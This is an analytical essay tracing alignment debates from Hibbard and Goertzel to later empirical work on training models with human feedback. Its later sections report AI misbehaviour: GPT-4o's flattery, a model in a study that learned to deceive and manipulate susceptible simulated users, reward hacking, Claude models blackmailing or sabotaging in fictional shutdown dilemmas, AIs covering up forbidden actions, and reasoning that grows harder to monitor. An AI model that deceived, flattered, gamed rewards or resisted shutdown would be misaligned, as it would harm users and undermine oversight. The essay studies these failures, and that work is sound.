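Relations with the Institute had nevertheless improved greatly since 2006. It awarded *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* its prize for the best safety paper at the 2012 conference on artificial general intelligence. In *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) warned that people would be unable to monitor the decisions of future AI systems. The 2015 edition of Hibbard's book lists MIRI as one of his two affiliations.

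In that book, Hibbard described his design as "collectivist and intrusive", which did not suit his somewhat libertarian instincts. He accepted it because he thought that competition among powerful AI systems might endanger humans and that safety rules would be hard to enforce on the competitors. He wanted AI developers to represent the interests of all future humans and to be open about their work. By 2019 he was calling for mandatory standards, and he suspected that the many voluntary codes of AI ethics were partly meant to avoid such standards.

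## 2010 to 2026: how Goertzel revised growth, choice and joy

Unlike Hibbard, who publicly withdrew his 2001 proposal, Goertzel did not retract his. Over two decades, though, he changed how he defined growth, choice and joy, who would supply a machine's values, and how hard the machine should pursue them.

In 2006 Goertzel restated growth, choice and joy as "Joy, Growth and Freedom". Goertzel and Pitt cite that version in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012). They take it to mean that a Friendly AI promotes people's joy and growth, individually and collectively, "while respecting the autonomy of human choice". This is much safer for people than the 2004 principle, which applied to the whole universe, because a machine that has to respect each person's choice can't override one unwilling person to create two free minds. But Goertzel's manifesto page *What Is Cosmism?*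 recommends joy, growth and freedom for "all beings", which again leaves humans competing with greater minds.

### Possibility and actuality

In *Joy, Growth and Choice (revisited, hopefully clarified)*, Goertzel (2011) admitted that he had never had a clear explanation of why these three values were basic. He defined growth as "the change from present possibility into future actuality", and choice as the change from future possibility into present actuality. A seed contains the possibility of a plant, and growth makes the plant actual. The same seed could become many different plants depending on its surroundings, and choice selects among them. If there were growth without choice, everything might flourish indiscriminately.

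The definitions fit together, but choice no longer protects people who do not want to be improved, as it did in 2004. If a frost that kills one shoot and spares another counts as choice, then a machine that decides everyone's future for them also counts.

Goertzel considered adding Self to the list, or the more general value of Reflection, which he defined as the "appearance of the whole within the part", as in a person's rough model of himself. He decided that both were probably unnecessary, because reflection is so useful for growth that it would develop anyway. He had left compassion out in 2004 for a similar reason. He did not define joy, writing that it "just is", which doesn't help a programmer who has to measure it.

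### Coherent Aggregated Volition

Goertzel had long been skeptical of Yudkowsky's Collective Volition. In *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, Goertzel (2005) called all ideas of this kind "highly science-fictional". He suspected that by the time anyone could build such a machine, humans would have ceded power to their creations or realized they never had it.

Five years later, Goertzel (2010) proposed a simpler alternative in *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, which began with an example from Yudkowsky's essay. Fred hates Steve and decides to murder him, but he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and that wiser Fred would be horrified. Yudkowsky therefore left the murder out of Fred's volition. In Goertzel's version, Fred decides to marry Susie because she reminds him of his mother, which would disgust a wiser Fred. Most people would not want a machine to overrule the marriage.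 Goertzel took "volition" to mean roughly what a person chooses, so Fred's volition includes both the marriage and the murder.

The method deals with the murder by combining Fred's wishes with everyone else's. Its basic unit is a "gobs", or goal and belief set. Goertzel kept goals and beliefs together because a goal often makes sense only in light of certain beliefs. The machine searches for one gobs that does well on four criteria: logical consistency, compactness, similarity to the gobses people actually hold, and evidence for its beliefs. The result would presumably exclude Fred's plan to kill Steve because few people share it and it conflicts with what most people want.

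The result depends on settings that Goertzel left open, including the kind of average. Suppose five villagers want 0, 0, 10, 20 and 100 percent of their common land to be forest. The machine will choose 10 percent if it minimizes the average distance from their wishes, and 26 percent if it minimizes the average squared distance. With higher powers, its choice approaches 50 percent. Goertzel called this flexibility a feature and expected groups to argue about the settings. Ed Porter, a commenter on the post, asked how much each goal matters to the people who hold it. The villager who wants 100 percent, for example, may depend on the forest for a living.

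Goertzel had chosen the values in Voluntary Joyous Growth himself, but Coherent Aggregated Volition would count growth, choice and joy only as far as people already held them. This was a considerable change, because in 2004 he had objected to relying on people's considered opinions, since the majority could be wrong, as it once was about slavery. The evidence criterion might remove some of the false beliefs that supported slavery, but not necessarily people's approval of it. Goertzel accepted that his method would probably inherit more of humanity's bad side than Yudkowsky's would.

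Goertzel had two reasons for preferring it anyway. In experiments with his reasoning program PLN, he had started with inconsistent beliefs and repaired them one at a time. The program sometimes ended up with very different beliefs from the ones it started with, even when a consistent set existed that was similar to the original. He acknowledged that this differs from extrapolating a person's wishes, but it does suggest how a series of sensible corrections could produce a Fred whom nobody recognizes. Goertzel also thought that part of being Fred was finding out for himself that he did not love Susie in the right way, and that a machine that acted on this conclusion in advance would deprive him of that experience.

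Goertzel thought researchers could already try the method on simple programs with explicit goals and beliefs. They could use it to choose a machine's goals, but not to determine whether the machine would keep those goals as it modified itself. He called this the main open question and left his ideas about it for a later post.

### Raising a machine instead of specifying it

By 2012 Goertzel preferred the name Coherent Blended Volition, because people had taken "aggregated" to mean a simple average. A blend keeps the essential parts of different views, and the people who hold those views must agree that it includes enough of their own. Goertzel and Pitt wanted people to do most of the blending themselves, helped by online tools, instead of leaving it to an optimizing program. They modeled this on a method used in South Africa to help end apartheid peacefully, in which opponents explore possible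 futures together in detail. Unlike a formula, this method lets people object. But it is slow, and Goertzel and Pitt admitted that the internet tends to bring together people who already agree.

They did not think anyone could guarantee a Friendly AI, so they looked for ways to make one more likely. Most of their nine measures concern the conditions in which a machine develops, and seven of the nine relate to its values.

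| Measure | Intended effect on the machine's values |
|---|---|
| Give it several kinds of ethical knowledge | It judges by similar past cases, empathy, reasoning and habit together. |
| Teach ethics in stages | It learns to share with others before it studies abstract justice, from teachers who follow their own rules. |
| Build a stable hierarchy of goals | A few top goals guide much of its activity, and one of them is to understand the others better. |
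| Keep early self-improvement slow | Regular contact with people makes it less likely to go astray as it changes. |
| Connect it to the "Global Brain" of people and the internet | Many people train it, and online consensus helps set its top goals. |
| Help people with opposing views reach agreement | Their blended view guides its top goals. |
| Create a community of AGIs | Machines with similar ethics correct one that goes wrong. |

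The other two are to develop ethical theory alongside the software, and to build AGI soon, while slower computers still keep progress gradual.

These measures do not specify what the top goals should be. In OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source AGI project, characters in a virtual world had demands such as energy, certainty and companionship. Goertzel and Pitt wrote that they had not chosen the social demands specifically to promote friendliness. They were studying how demands interact. This is useful preparation, but it does not test whether good values last.

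### The Mickey Mouse universe

In January 2012 Goertzel discussed intelligence and goals with Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*). Goertzel defined intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments. By that definition, a machine could be highly intelligent and want to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel felt this goal was stupid, "somehow out of harmony with the Cosmos", and wanted an account of intelligence that would explain why. Muehlhauser replied that it was stupid only by the standards of someone with different goals. He considered goals logically independent of intelligence, a view now known as the orthogonality thesis.

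Muehlhauser was right about the logic, but the logic doesn't show how likely anyone is to build such a machine. Goertzel made that point central to *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, his October 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book. He granted that an arbitrarily intelligent mind could in theory have arbitrarily stupid values, but argued that nobody will choose a machine at random from all possible minds. He argued that people will create "mind children" that start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans.

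This is a good reply to arguments about random minds. It does not answer Yudkowsky's objection to Hibbard, which was about a machine whose designers wanted people to be happy but specified that goal badly.

Goertzel also argued that intelligence and compassion tend to go together in nature. Mammals are generally more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and humans extend their compassion more widely than most other mammals. But mammals also care for their young, and many live in groups, which may explain their compassion better than intelligence does. And despite their wider compassion, humans kill other animals in slaughterhouses. Goertzel's other evidence was that training can influence the behavior of large language models. This makes teaching values to AI more plausible, but it also suggests that a model's values depend on its training, not just its intelligence.

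### Goals about goals

In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), Goertzel returned to the problem he had left open in 2010. A metagoal is a goal about how to manage one's goals. One kind would keep a machine's top-level goals stable, and another would let them change only gradually.

Part of the mathematics concerns contractions. A rule F is a contraction if applying it to any two points always brings them closer together by at least a fixed proportion:

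d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y), with c < 1

Applying such a rule repeatedly leads to a single fixed point, which the rule leaves unchanged. In an invented example, a number represents a machine's goals, and each rewrite halves the number and adds 3. A machine that starts at 10 moves to 8, 7 and 6.5, while one that starts at 2 moves to 4, 5 and 5.5, so both approach 6. Goertzel applied the idea to probabilities over a machine's possible states, treating the machine's self-modification over a period of time as the rule.

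This expresses mathematically his 2004 hope that good values would be an attractor. But the machine that started at 10 ends up with stable goals that differ from its original ones. Designers would also have to show that the fixed point is close to the values they wanted, which the theorem does not do. The theorem also does not favor abstract goals over specific ones.

Goertzel expected real machines to combine the two kinds of metagoal. A machine that found its goals very hard to satisfy would tend to change them. If both metagoals seemed to make survival or growth infeasible, it could set both aside and try "more adventurous self-modification". This exception is dangerous because trying to shut down a misbehaving machine threatens its survival, and so could trigger the self-modification.

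He also rejected making part of an advanced AI unchangeable, because the adaptable parts would often find ways around the fixed ones. That objection casts doubt on the Singularity Steward he had considered in 2004, which was meant to stay the same while learning enough to police new technology. In 2012 he and Pitt had still thought that a temporary version, the "AGI Nanny", was possible in principle.

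### What Goertzel expects now

Shapira interviewed Goertzel in 2026 in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. Goertzel said he had a reasonably rigorous argument that a compassionate superintelligence with the right design would probably remain compassionate as it modified itself. He thought a superintelligence might also become compassionate after a nasty start, but said, "I’ve tried to convince myself it’s the case and haven’t quite managed to yet." In 2004 he had left open whether all minds would eventually settle into the same state whatever people did. In 2026 he advised starting the machine well inside the "attractor basin" of compassionate minds.

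Goertzel's argument gives the least assurance about the period he thinks is most dangerous, between the first human-level AGI (which he expects around 2029) and superintelligence. The argument works best for a machine powerful enough to simulate the effects of a change before making it, and he could not extend it to one that is barely as intelligent as a human.

In 2004 Goertzel expected compassion to follow from growth, choice and joy, but he later told Shapira that compassion and benefit to others should be among the top-level goals. This makes the machine's kindness depend less on whether people are useful to it. He still thinks that people who expect a superintelligence to accumulate resources are projecting human motives onto it. He called the orthogonality thesis "very dishonest and misleading", though he agreed that its weakest form, that an intelligent mind with terrible values is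 possible, is probably true.

Goertzel compared alignment to bringing up children, and said that raising his own to be warm and compassionate had not been that hard. Shapira pointed out that much of children's compassion may be built in. Goertzel agreed that the capacity is built in and said an AI would need a suitable design as well as a good upbringing. But parents never have to design that capacity, and designing it is much of the alignment problem.

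Goertzel also wants many people to own and govern AGI, so that no company or government can impose narrow goals on it. That would help with the conflicts of interest that worried Hibbard. But if a machine's starting values matter as much as Goertzel thinks, open software also lets more people build one with bad values. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged in 2012 that malevolent groups might copy an open project.

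### Enough instead of as much as possible

Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, describe a machine that no longer maximizes its values. It has needs such as competence, reducing uncertainty, nurturing, and legitimacy (staying within ethical and safety limits), and it tries to keep each one within an acceptable range, as a body regulates its temperature. They explicitly do not want a "pathological caretaker" that maximizes nurturing forever. A machine that regulates its needs this way has less reason to fill the universe with one good thing, though it might still go to extremes to make sure a need stayed in range.

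Two broader goals, transcendence and individuation, shape the rest. Transcendence favors exploration and change, which continues the old value of growth, while individuation favors self-preservation, a stable identity and safety limits. Neither joy nor choice appears as an overall goal. This design makes self-preservation one of its two main drives, whereas Hibbard had insisted in 2001 that a machine should have no values in its own interest.

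The machine scores each possible action a like this:

Score(a) = ∑ᵢ wᵢ × (∏ⱼ Cᵢⱼ(a))^(1/pᵢ) × ∏ₖ (1 − Dᵢₖ(a))

For each goal i, w is its weight, C represents the considerations in favor of the action, p is the number of those considerations, and D represents the objections. Because the formula multiplies the considerations, strength on one can't hide a complete failure on another. Mikeda and Goertzel say that strong objections, especially about legitimacy or safety, act almost as a veto.

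But the formula applies each objection within one goal and then adds the goals together. Suppose nurturing and legitimacy each have a weight of 0.5. One action scores 1 for nurturing, but an objection reduces its legitimacy score to 0, so its total is 0.5. Another scores 0.4 on both, so its total is 0.4. The machine chooses the first action, even though it scores 0 for legitimacy. To make the objection a veto, designers would have to enter it under every goal or apply it to the total. The 2004 principle had the same weakness because it was also a weighted average.

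### The experiments

In 2004 Goertzel called for experiments comparing how long abstract and specific goals last in self-modifying programs, but he does not appear to have published any. In 2024 he still listed practical experiments with metagoals among the next steps. Mikeda and Goertzel report no experiments either, and say that their design is not a complete implemented system. They have not yet fully connected their scoring rule to the mathematics that is supposed to keep the machine stable.

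The nearest thing to a test of whether values last is OmegaClaw, an assistant that combines a language model with symbolic memory and can rewrite its own code during a conversation. Goertzel told Shapira that it sometimes disables itself or badly misunderstands what a user wants. His team now has it try changes on a clone first, a precaution he had discussed with Yudkowsky in 2001. These failures show that self-modification can go wrong in ordinary ways, but they reveal little about whether values last, because OmegaClaw did not yet have a sophisticated goal system. Goertzel expected to add one by the end of the summer of 2026 and to begin experiments on managing misalignment that fall. Those experiments could show whether an assistant keeps its compassionate goals when it changes its code. To test the 2004 claim that abstract values outlast human ones, he would also need to give some copies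 only growth, choice and joy as goals.

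## 2013 to 2026: the dispute reargued, and evidence from machines trained on human approval

In 2012 Hibbard called the argument about smiling faces moot, but others continued it. At first they had only thought experiments, as he and Yudkowsky had. Then companies began training language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and researchers could measure what a machine learns when its reward depends on human approval.

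### A genie that knows what you meant

In 2013 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, argued against a popular version of Hibbard's defense. It held that a superintelligence asked to fulfill your values would either work out what you meant and do it, or be too stupid to be dangerous. Bensinger answered that the machine might understand you perfectly without having the goal of doing what you meant.

He distinguished the seed AI that people write from the superintelligence it later becomes. The superintelligence could explain exactly how its programmers should have defined their wishes, but its goals come from the definition they wrote earlier, when nobody understood those wishes as well. Telling the seed to become Friendly once it is clever enough doesn't help, because somebody still has to specify what counts as Friendly.

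This is one of the three failures that Hibbard and Yudkowsky had conflated in 2006, and Bensinger's account of it is hard to fault. A later commenter objected that the account assumes programmers write a machine's goals by hand, so it shows only that a machine might ignore what people mean, not that it probably will. The objection is fair, since language models get whatever goals they have from training on text and examples full of human meanings.

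Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher who had written a paper with Goertzel, took Hibbard's side. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* (2014), he considered a machine that puts everyone on a dopamine drip to make them happy. The machine would know that its reasoning can go wrong, and its makers would be telling it that this plan was such an error. He argued that it would proceed only if it followed a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" and treated its own conclusions as beyond question. A machine with that contradiction built in would have made similar mistakes throughout its development, so it would never have become superintelligent.

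One reply, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, denies that the machine needs any such doctrine. The machine would listen to the protests and correctly conclude that its programmers now considered its goal a mistake, but it would carry on because nobody had built it to do what they wanted. This removes the contradiction. A burglar can likewise learn that the homeowner objects without finding an error in his plan.

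Loosemore had a better argument about what he called checking code, which would make the machine consult its programmers whenever its plans seemed to differ from their intentions. In a 2011 paper that Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that checking was an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains to do so. Loosemore asked why a machine that has to consult people before it acts would not consult them about the rewiring.

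He was right that a rule to ask first is different from a goal of hearing "yes". The designers would still have to make the machine follow the rule even when getting around it would serve its other goals. They would also have to specify what counts as asking, because a machine could get people to agree to the rewiring by describing it misleadingly.

Loosemore expected real intelligence to come from "swarm relaxation", in which huge numbers of simple units settle on an answer by satisfying many weak constraints at once. Such a system would have no single goal statement that could go wrong. He counted about seven billion humans as working examples and found no general intelligence based on logic. Language models are neural networks, so they are much closer to his swarm than to his logical machine. He predicted that swarm systems would be "inherently stable", but language models have learned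 to flatter and deceive the people who rate them.

### Could a network learn to recognize happiness?

By 2022 neural networks were far better at recognizing things than they had been in 2006, and the dispute resumed in the comments on Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), a list of gaps in the argument that superhuman AI threatens human existence. One commenter defended Hibbard against what they considered a caricature. They argued that Hibbard had wanted engineers to train the recognizer first, so it didn't matter that a finished superintelligence might understand people without caring about them. In their view, the plan depended on whether engineers could train a good enough recognizer in time, and deep learning had made that more likely. The commenter still did not expect the 2001 plan to work as written.

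The main critic in the exchange doubted that a weak system could learn a reliable concept of happiness, since people don't have a clear one. A system capable of learning it might already be too powerful to retrain. The critic also thought nobody knew how to make a machine pursue a chosen concept, even one as simple as "diamond".

The critic's strongest objection applies even if a network trained on people's labels predicts them perfectly. To do that, it has to predict people's mistakes too, so it learns what looks like happiness to the person doing the labeling. A powerful machine could then earn a high score with scenes that would convince someone who watched for 15 seconds.

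A third commenter brought up Yudkowsky's example, in *Magical Categories*, of a network that was supposed to learn chess from won and lost games. The Go program AlphaGo had since done something similar. After practicing against itself, its move-choosing network won 85% of its games against a program of amateur rank, without looking ahead. That counts against Yudkowsky's example. But the rules of Go determine who won, and no move can change them, whereas a machine can influence the people who decide whether someone looks happy.

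The critic conceded that a more modest plan looked better than it had in 2008. Developers might teach a system a concept such as "being helpful" well enough for it to help them supervise more capable systems.

### GPT-4 and the meaning of "good"

A year later the argument turned to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, which usually did what people meant and gave sensible answers to ethical questions. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, thought this should make Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI more optimistic. He accepted that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and that making it care about them was a separate problem. But he argued that they had also expected difficulty with an intermediate problem, building a function that tells people how good an outcome is. He thought GPT-4 came close to being such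 a function, since anybody could describe an outcome and ask how good it was.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He said that it is much easier to get something into a machine's predictions than into its preferences, and that the complexity of human values matters because it makes the latter harder. Barnett answered that he had explicitly said he was not accusing MIRI of expecting machines to lack understanding.

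Barnett had a good case on the history. Yudkowsky had written in *Magical Categories* that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication". He meant the problem of conveying the boundaries of categories such as "good", which no set of training examples could fully mark out. Barnett also quoted a MIRI colleague of Yudkowsky's, who conceded that neither of them had expected AI to become so good with language so early.

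It is less clear how much this helps. One skeptic compared consulting GPT-4 to dialing a random phone number and asking whoever answers what is good, which is also easy to program but which nobody thinks solves the problem. Others replied that the stranger would be slower than the machine and know little about the decision, while developers can build a language model into the machine's own thinking. Another commenter asked how anyone knew that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and had none of its own.

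Perhaps the most useful contribution came from a commenter who granted that current models care about people's preferences to some extent, but asked whether they would still do so when they became much more powerful and pursued their goals much harder. A function that gives good answers when people consult it can give bad ones when a machine searches for whatever it rates highest. Developers train language models against a function of this kind, so they had already begun to find out how large that difference is.

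### From judgments to a reward

Training on human feedback starts with a model that has learned to predict text and has usually studied examples of good answers. People then compare two of its answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers use many such judgments to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. In the usual method, the difference between two scores gives the probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

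P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made.

The language model, now called the policy, then writes new answers. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, developers also subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

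net reward = r − β × ln(p / p₀)

Here p is the probability that the policy now gives this answer, p₀ is the probability that the starting model would have given it, and β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.5. An answer that scores 5 but has become 1,000 times as likely has a net reward of about 1.5. One that scores 3 and has become twice as likely has a net reward of about 2.7, so training favors the second answer. The penalty discourages strange answers that the reward model happens to score highly.

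Hibbard's 2004 design also used one learning process to judge and another to act, but the two schemes differ in several ways.

| | Hibbard's 2004 design | Training on human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| What people judge | Whether the machine has correctly recognized humans and their happiness | Which answer is better |
| Whose judgments count | Everyone the machine currently recognizes as human | Paid raters, and sometimes users |
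| When the judging part learns | All the time | Mostly before the policy trains, though developers may update it between rounds |
| What the acting part is rewarded for | People's happiness | The score of an answer or task |
| Penalty for changing too much | None | Usually one for moving away from the starting model |

The method's results are relevant to Hibbard's proposal because both schemes depend on people's approval being a good guide to what is good for them. The resemblance does not show that Hibbard influenced the method's developers.

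### The flattering GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early account of the cause. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It said that user ratings can favor agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem.

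OpenAI's usual tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the users' positive response.

This is mainly an example of a machine that learned the wrong category. A thumbs-up shows that somebody liked an answer at the time, but the training treated it as a sign that the answer was good. Hibbard had relied on people to correct such mistakes. People did correct this one within days, though the first users OpenAI asked had approved of the fault.

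OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Hibbard had made the same change to his proposal in 2005. Giving weight to long-term satisfaction should discourage flattery that people come to regret, but not changes to people that leave them permanently content.

### Learning which users to manipulate

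In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model trains mainly on user ratings. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round, it talked with users simulated by other language models, which gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made answers with a thumbs-up more likely and those with a thumbs-down less likely. The conversations started from 128,000 different situations of four types.

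| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a harmful desire | Encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | Claim that it had made the booking, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | The user trying it and having a good time at first | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
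| Politics | Agreeing with the user | Endorse the user's opinions, however extreme |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in larger models from Google's Gemma-2 family.

Most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging their drug habit, so the researchers ran a version in which only 2% of the therapy users rewarded this. The model learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful desires and gave everyone else appropriate advice, which earns the most approval across both groups.

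Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change after training, and none when 2% of users were susceptible. This supports Yudkowsky's 2003 warning that a machine with a bad goal could look fine in testing. In this case, the tests missed the problem because they included too few of the people the model mistreated, and as far as anyone knows the model did not hide anything on purpose.

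To reduce the harm, the researchers added ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. This improved the model's safety scores but reduced the harm only slightly. They also had another AI remove harmful conversations before training, which worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about the ticket and instead learned to steer people away from booking one, which is harder to detect.

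The experiment also bears on the failure Hibbard admitted in 2012, in which a machine changes people to make them easier to satisfy. In the advice setting, the model got better ratings by influencing what its users did. The false booking is closer to Yudkowsky's speakers chirping "yes", since the user's approval was real but rested on a lie. Hibbard's 2004 remedy was to keep asking people, but Williams and colleagues collected new ratings in every round, and the manipulation grew because it earned better ratings.

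The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning. The reasoning nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes described manipulating people for their own good. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this does not establish whether the model understood the harm and ignored it.

None of the users were real, and the researchers called the advice setting unrealistic. But they pointed out that a few susceptible people would be enough for a model to learn the behavior.

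### Pushing a reward model too far

In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how a score diverges from the quality it is supposed to track. They used one reward model as the "gold" standard, in place of human judges, and trained other models to imitate it. They then optimized answers to score well on an imitation and scored those answers with the gold model. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score first rose roughly with the square root of K, a measure of how far the answers had moved from those of the original model, and then fell.

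For the simple method of generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score, Gao and colleagues fitted this curve:

R = d × (α − β × d), where d = √K

If α is 1 and β is 0.1, true quality rises to 2.5 when d is 5 and falls back to zero when d is 10. The imitation's own score keeps rising, so someone who watched only that score would see steady progress.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern across several ways of training a model or choosing among its answers. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a small example from legal reasoning. Training rewarded the surface features of a good answer and did not penalize a model for avoiding a definite one, so evasion was the best way to earn the reward. On 84 cases kept out of the training, the answers looked more competent but were less often right. The model also did well on a separate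 score that the researchers had designed to detect this evasion.

Optimizing a flawed score does not always make results worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that scores every answer 3 points too high. It still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer does no harm. Errors matter when they favor particular answers that optimization can find. In one case the paper cites, changing a prompt raised a system's score for how well its stated reasons matched the expected ones from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system was copying the vocabulary of the expected reasons and had become no more precise at finding defects.

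All this work is about learning the wrong category, and it supports the 2022 critic's objection about labels. It also shows that the failure can be more gradual and less complete than in the smiley story. Optimization usually helps at first, and developers who check the results against fresh human judgments can stop before quality falls, if those judgments are reliable.

### How far trained values carry over

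Yudkowsky meant his list of 15 labeled items to show that a machine can fit all its training examples and still apply a different rule to new cases. Anthropic has tested something similar with the behavior of its Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things 22% of the time on average.

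The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, but its rate of misbehavior fell only to 15%. When the examples also had the AI discuss its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, so the good test scores were misleading.

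Training on a very different set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice, produced the same improvement on the test with one twenty-eighth as much data. The resulting model also did best in a broader automated assessment. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, and the rate of misbehavior rose to 19% when the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the company's statement of its values.

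In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about that statement and on stories about AIs behaving well. This cut its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

The results bear on two of the failures. The model trained on near-copies of the test seems to have learned too narrow a category, something like "resist temptation in stories of this kind". The advice experiment is also about motivation. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted the advice itself, with special instructions, so it could already explain how to behave well in a dilemma, but it often behaved badly when it faced one. Training on its own explanations brought its conduct closer to them. This is encouraging for people who hope to use a language model's understanding of values, but bad behavior still occurred at a rate of 1% or 19% in the company's own tests.

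Seven months later, Anthropic was still cautious. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often carries over poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reported that Claude and other AIs had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

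In all these cases, people still controlled the machine. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o in a day, and the models that manipulated simulated users could not stop researchers from retraining them. The dilemmas in *Teaching Claude Why* come closest to what Yudkowsky feared, because an AI may blackmail engineers to avoid a shutdown, but the engineers are fictional. Nobody has tested a system that could overpower the people who judge it, which is the kind his 2003 objection was about.

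Evidence from weaker systems will also be harder to collect if people cannot follow those systems' reasoning. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.
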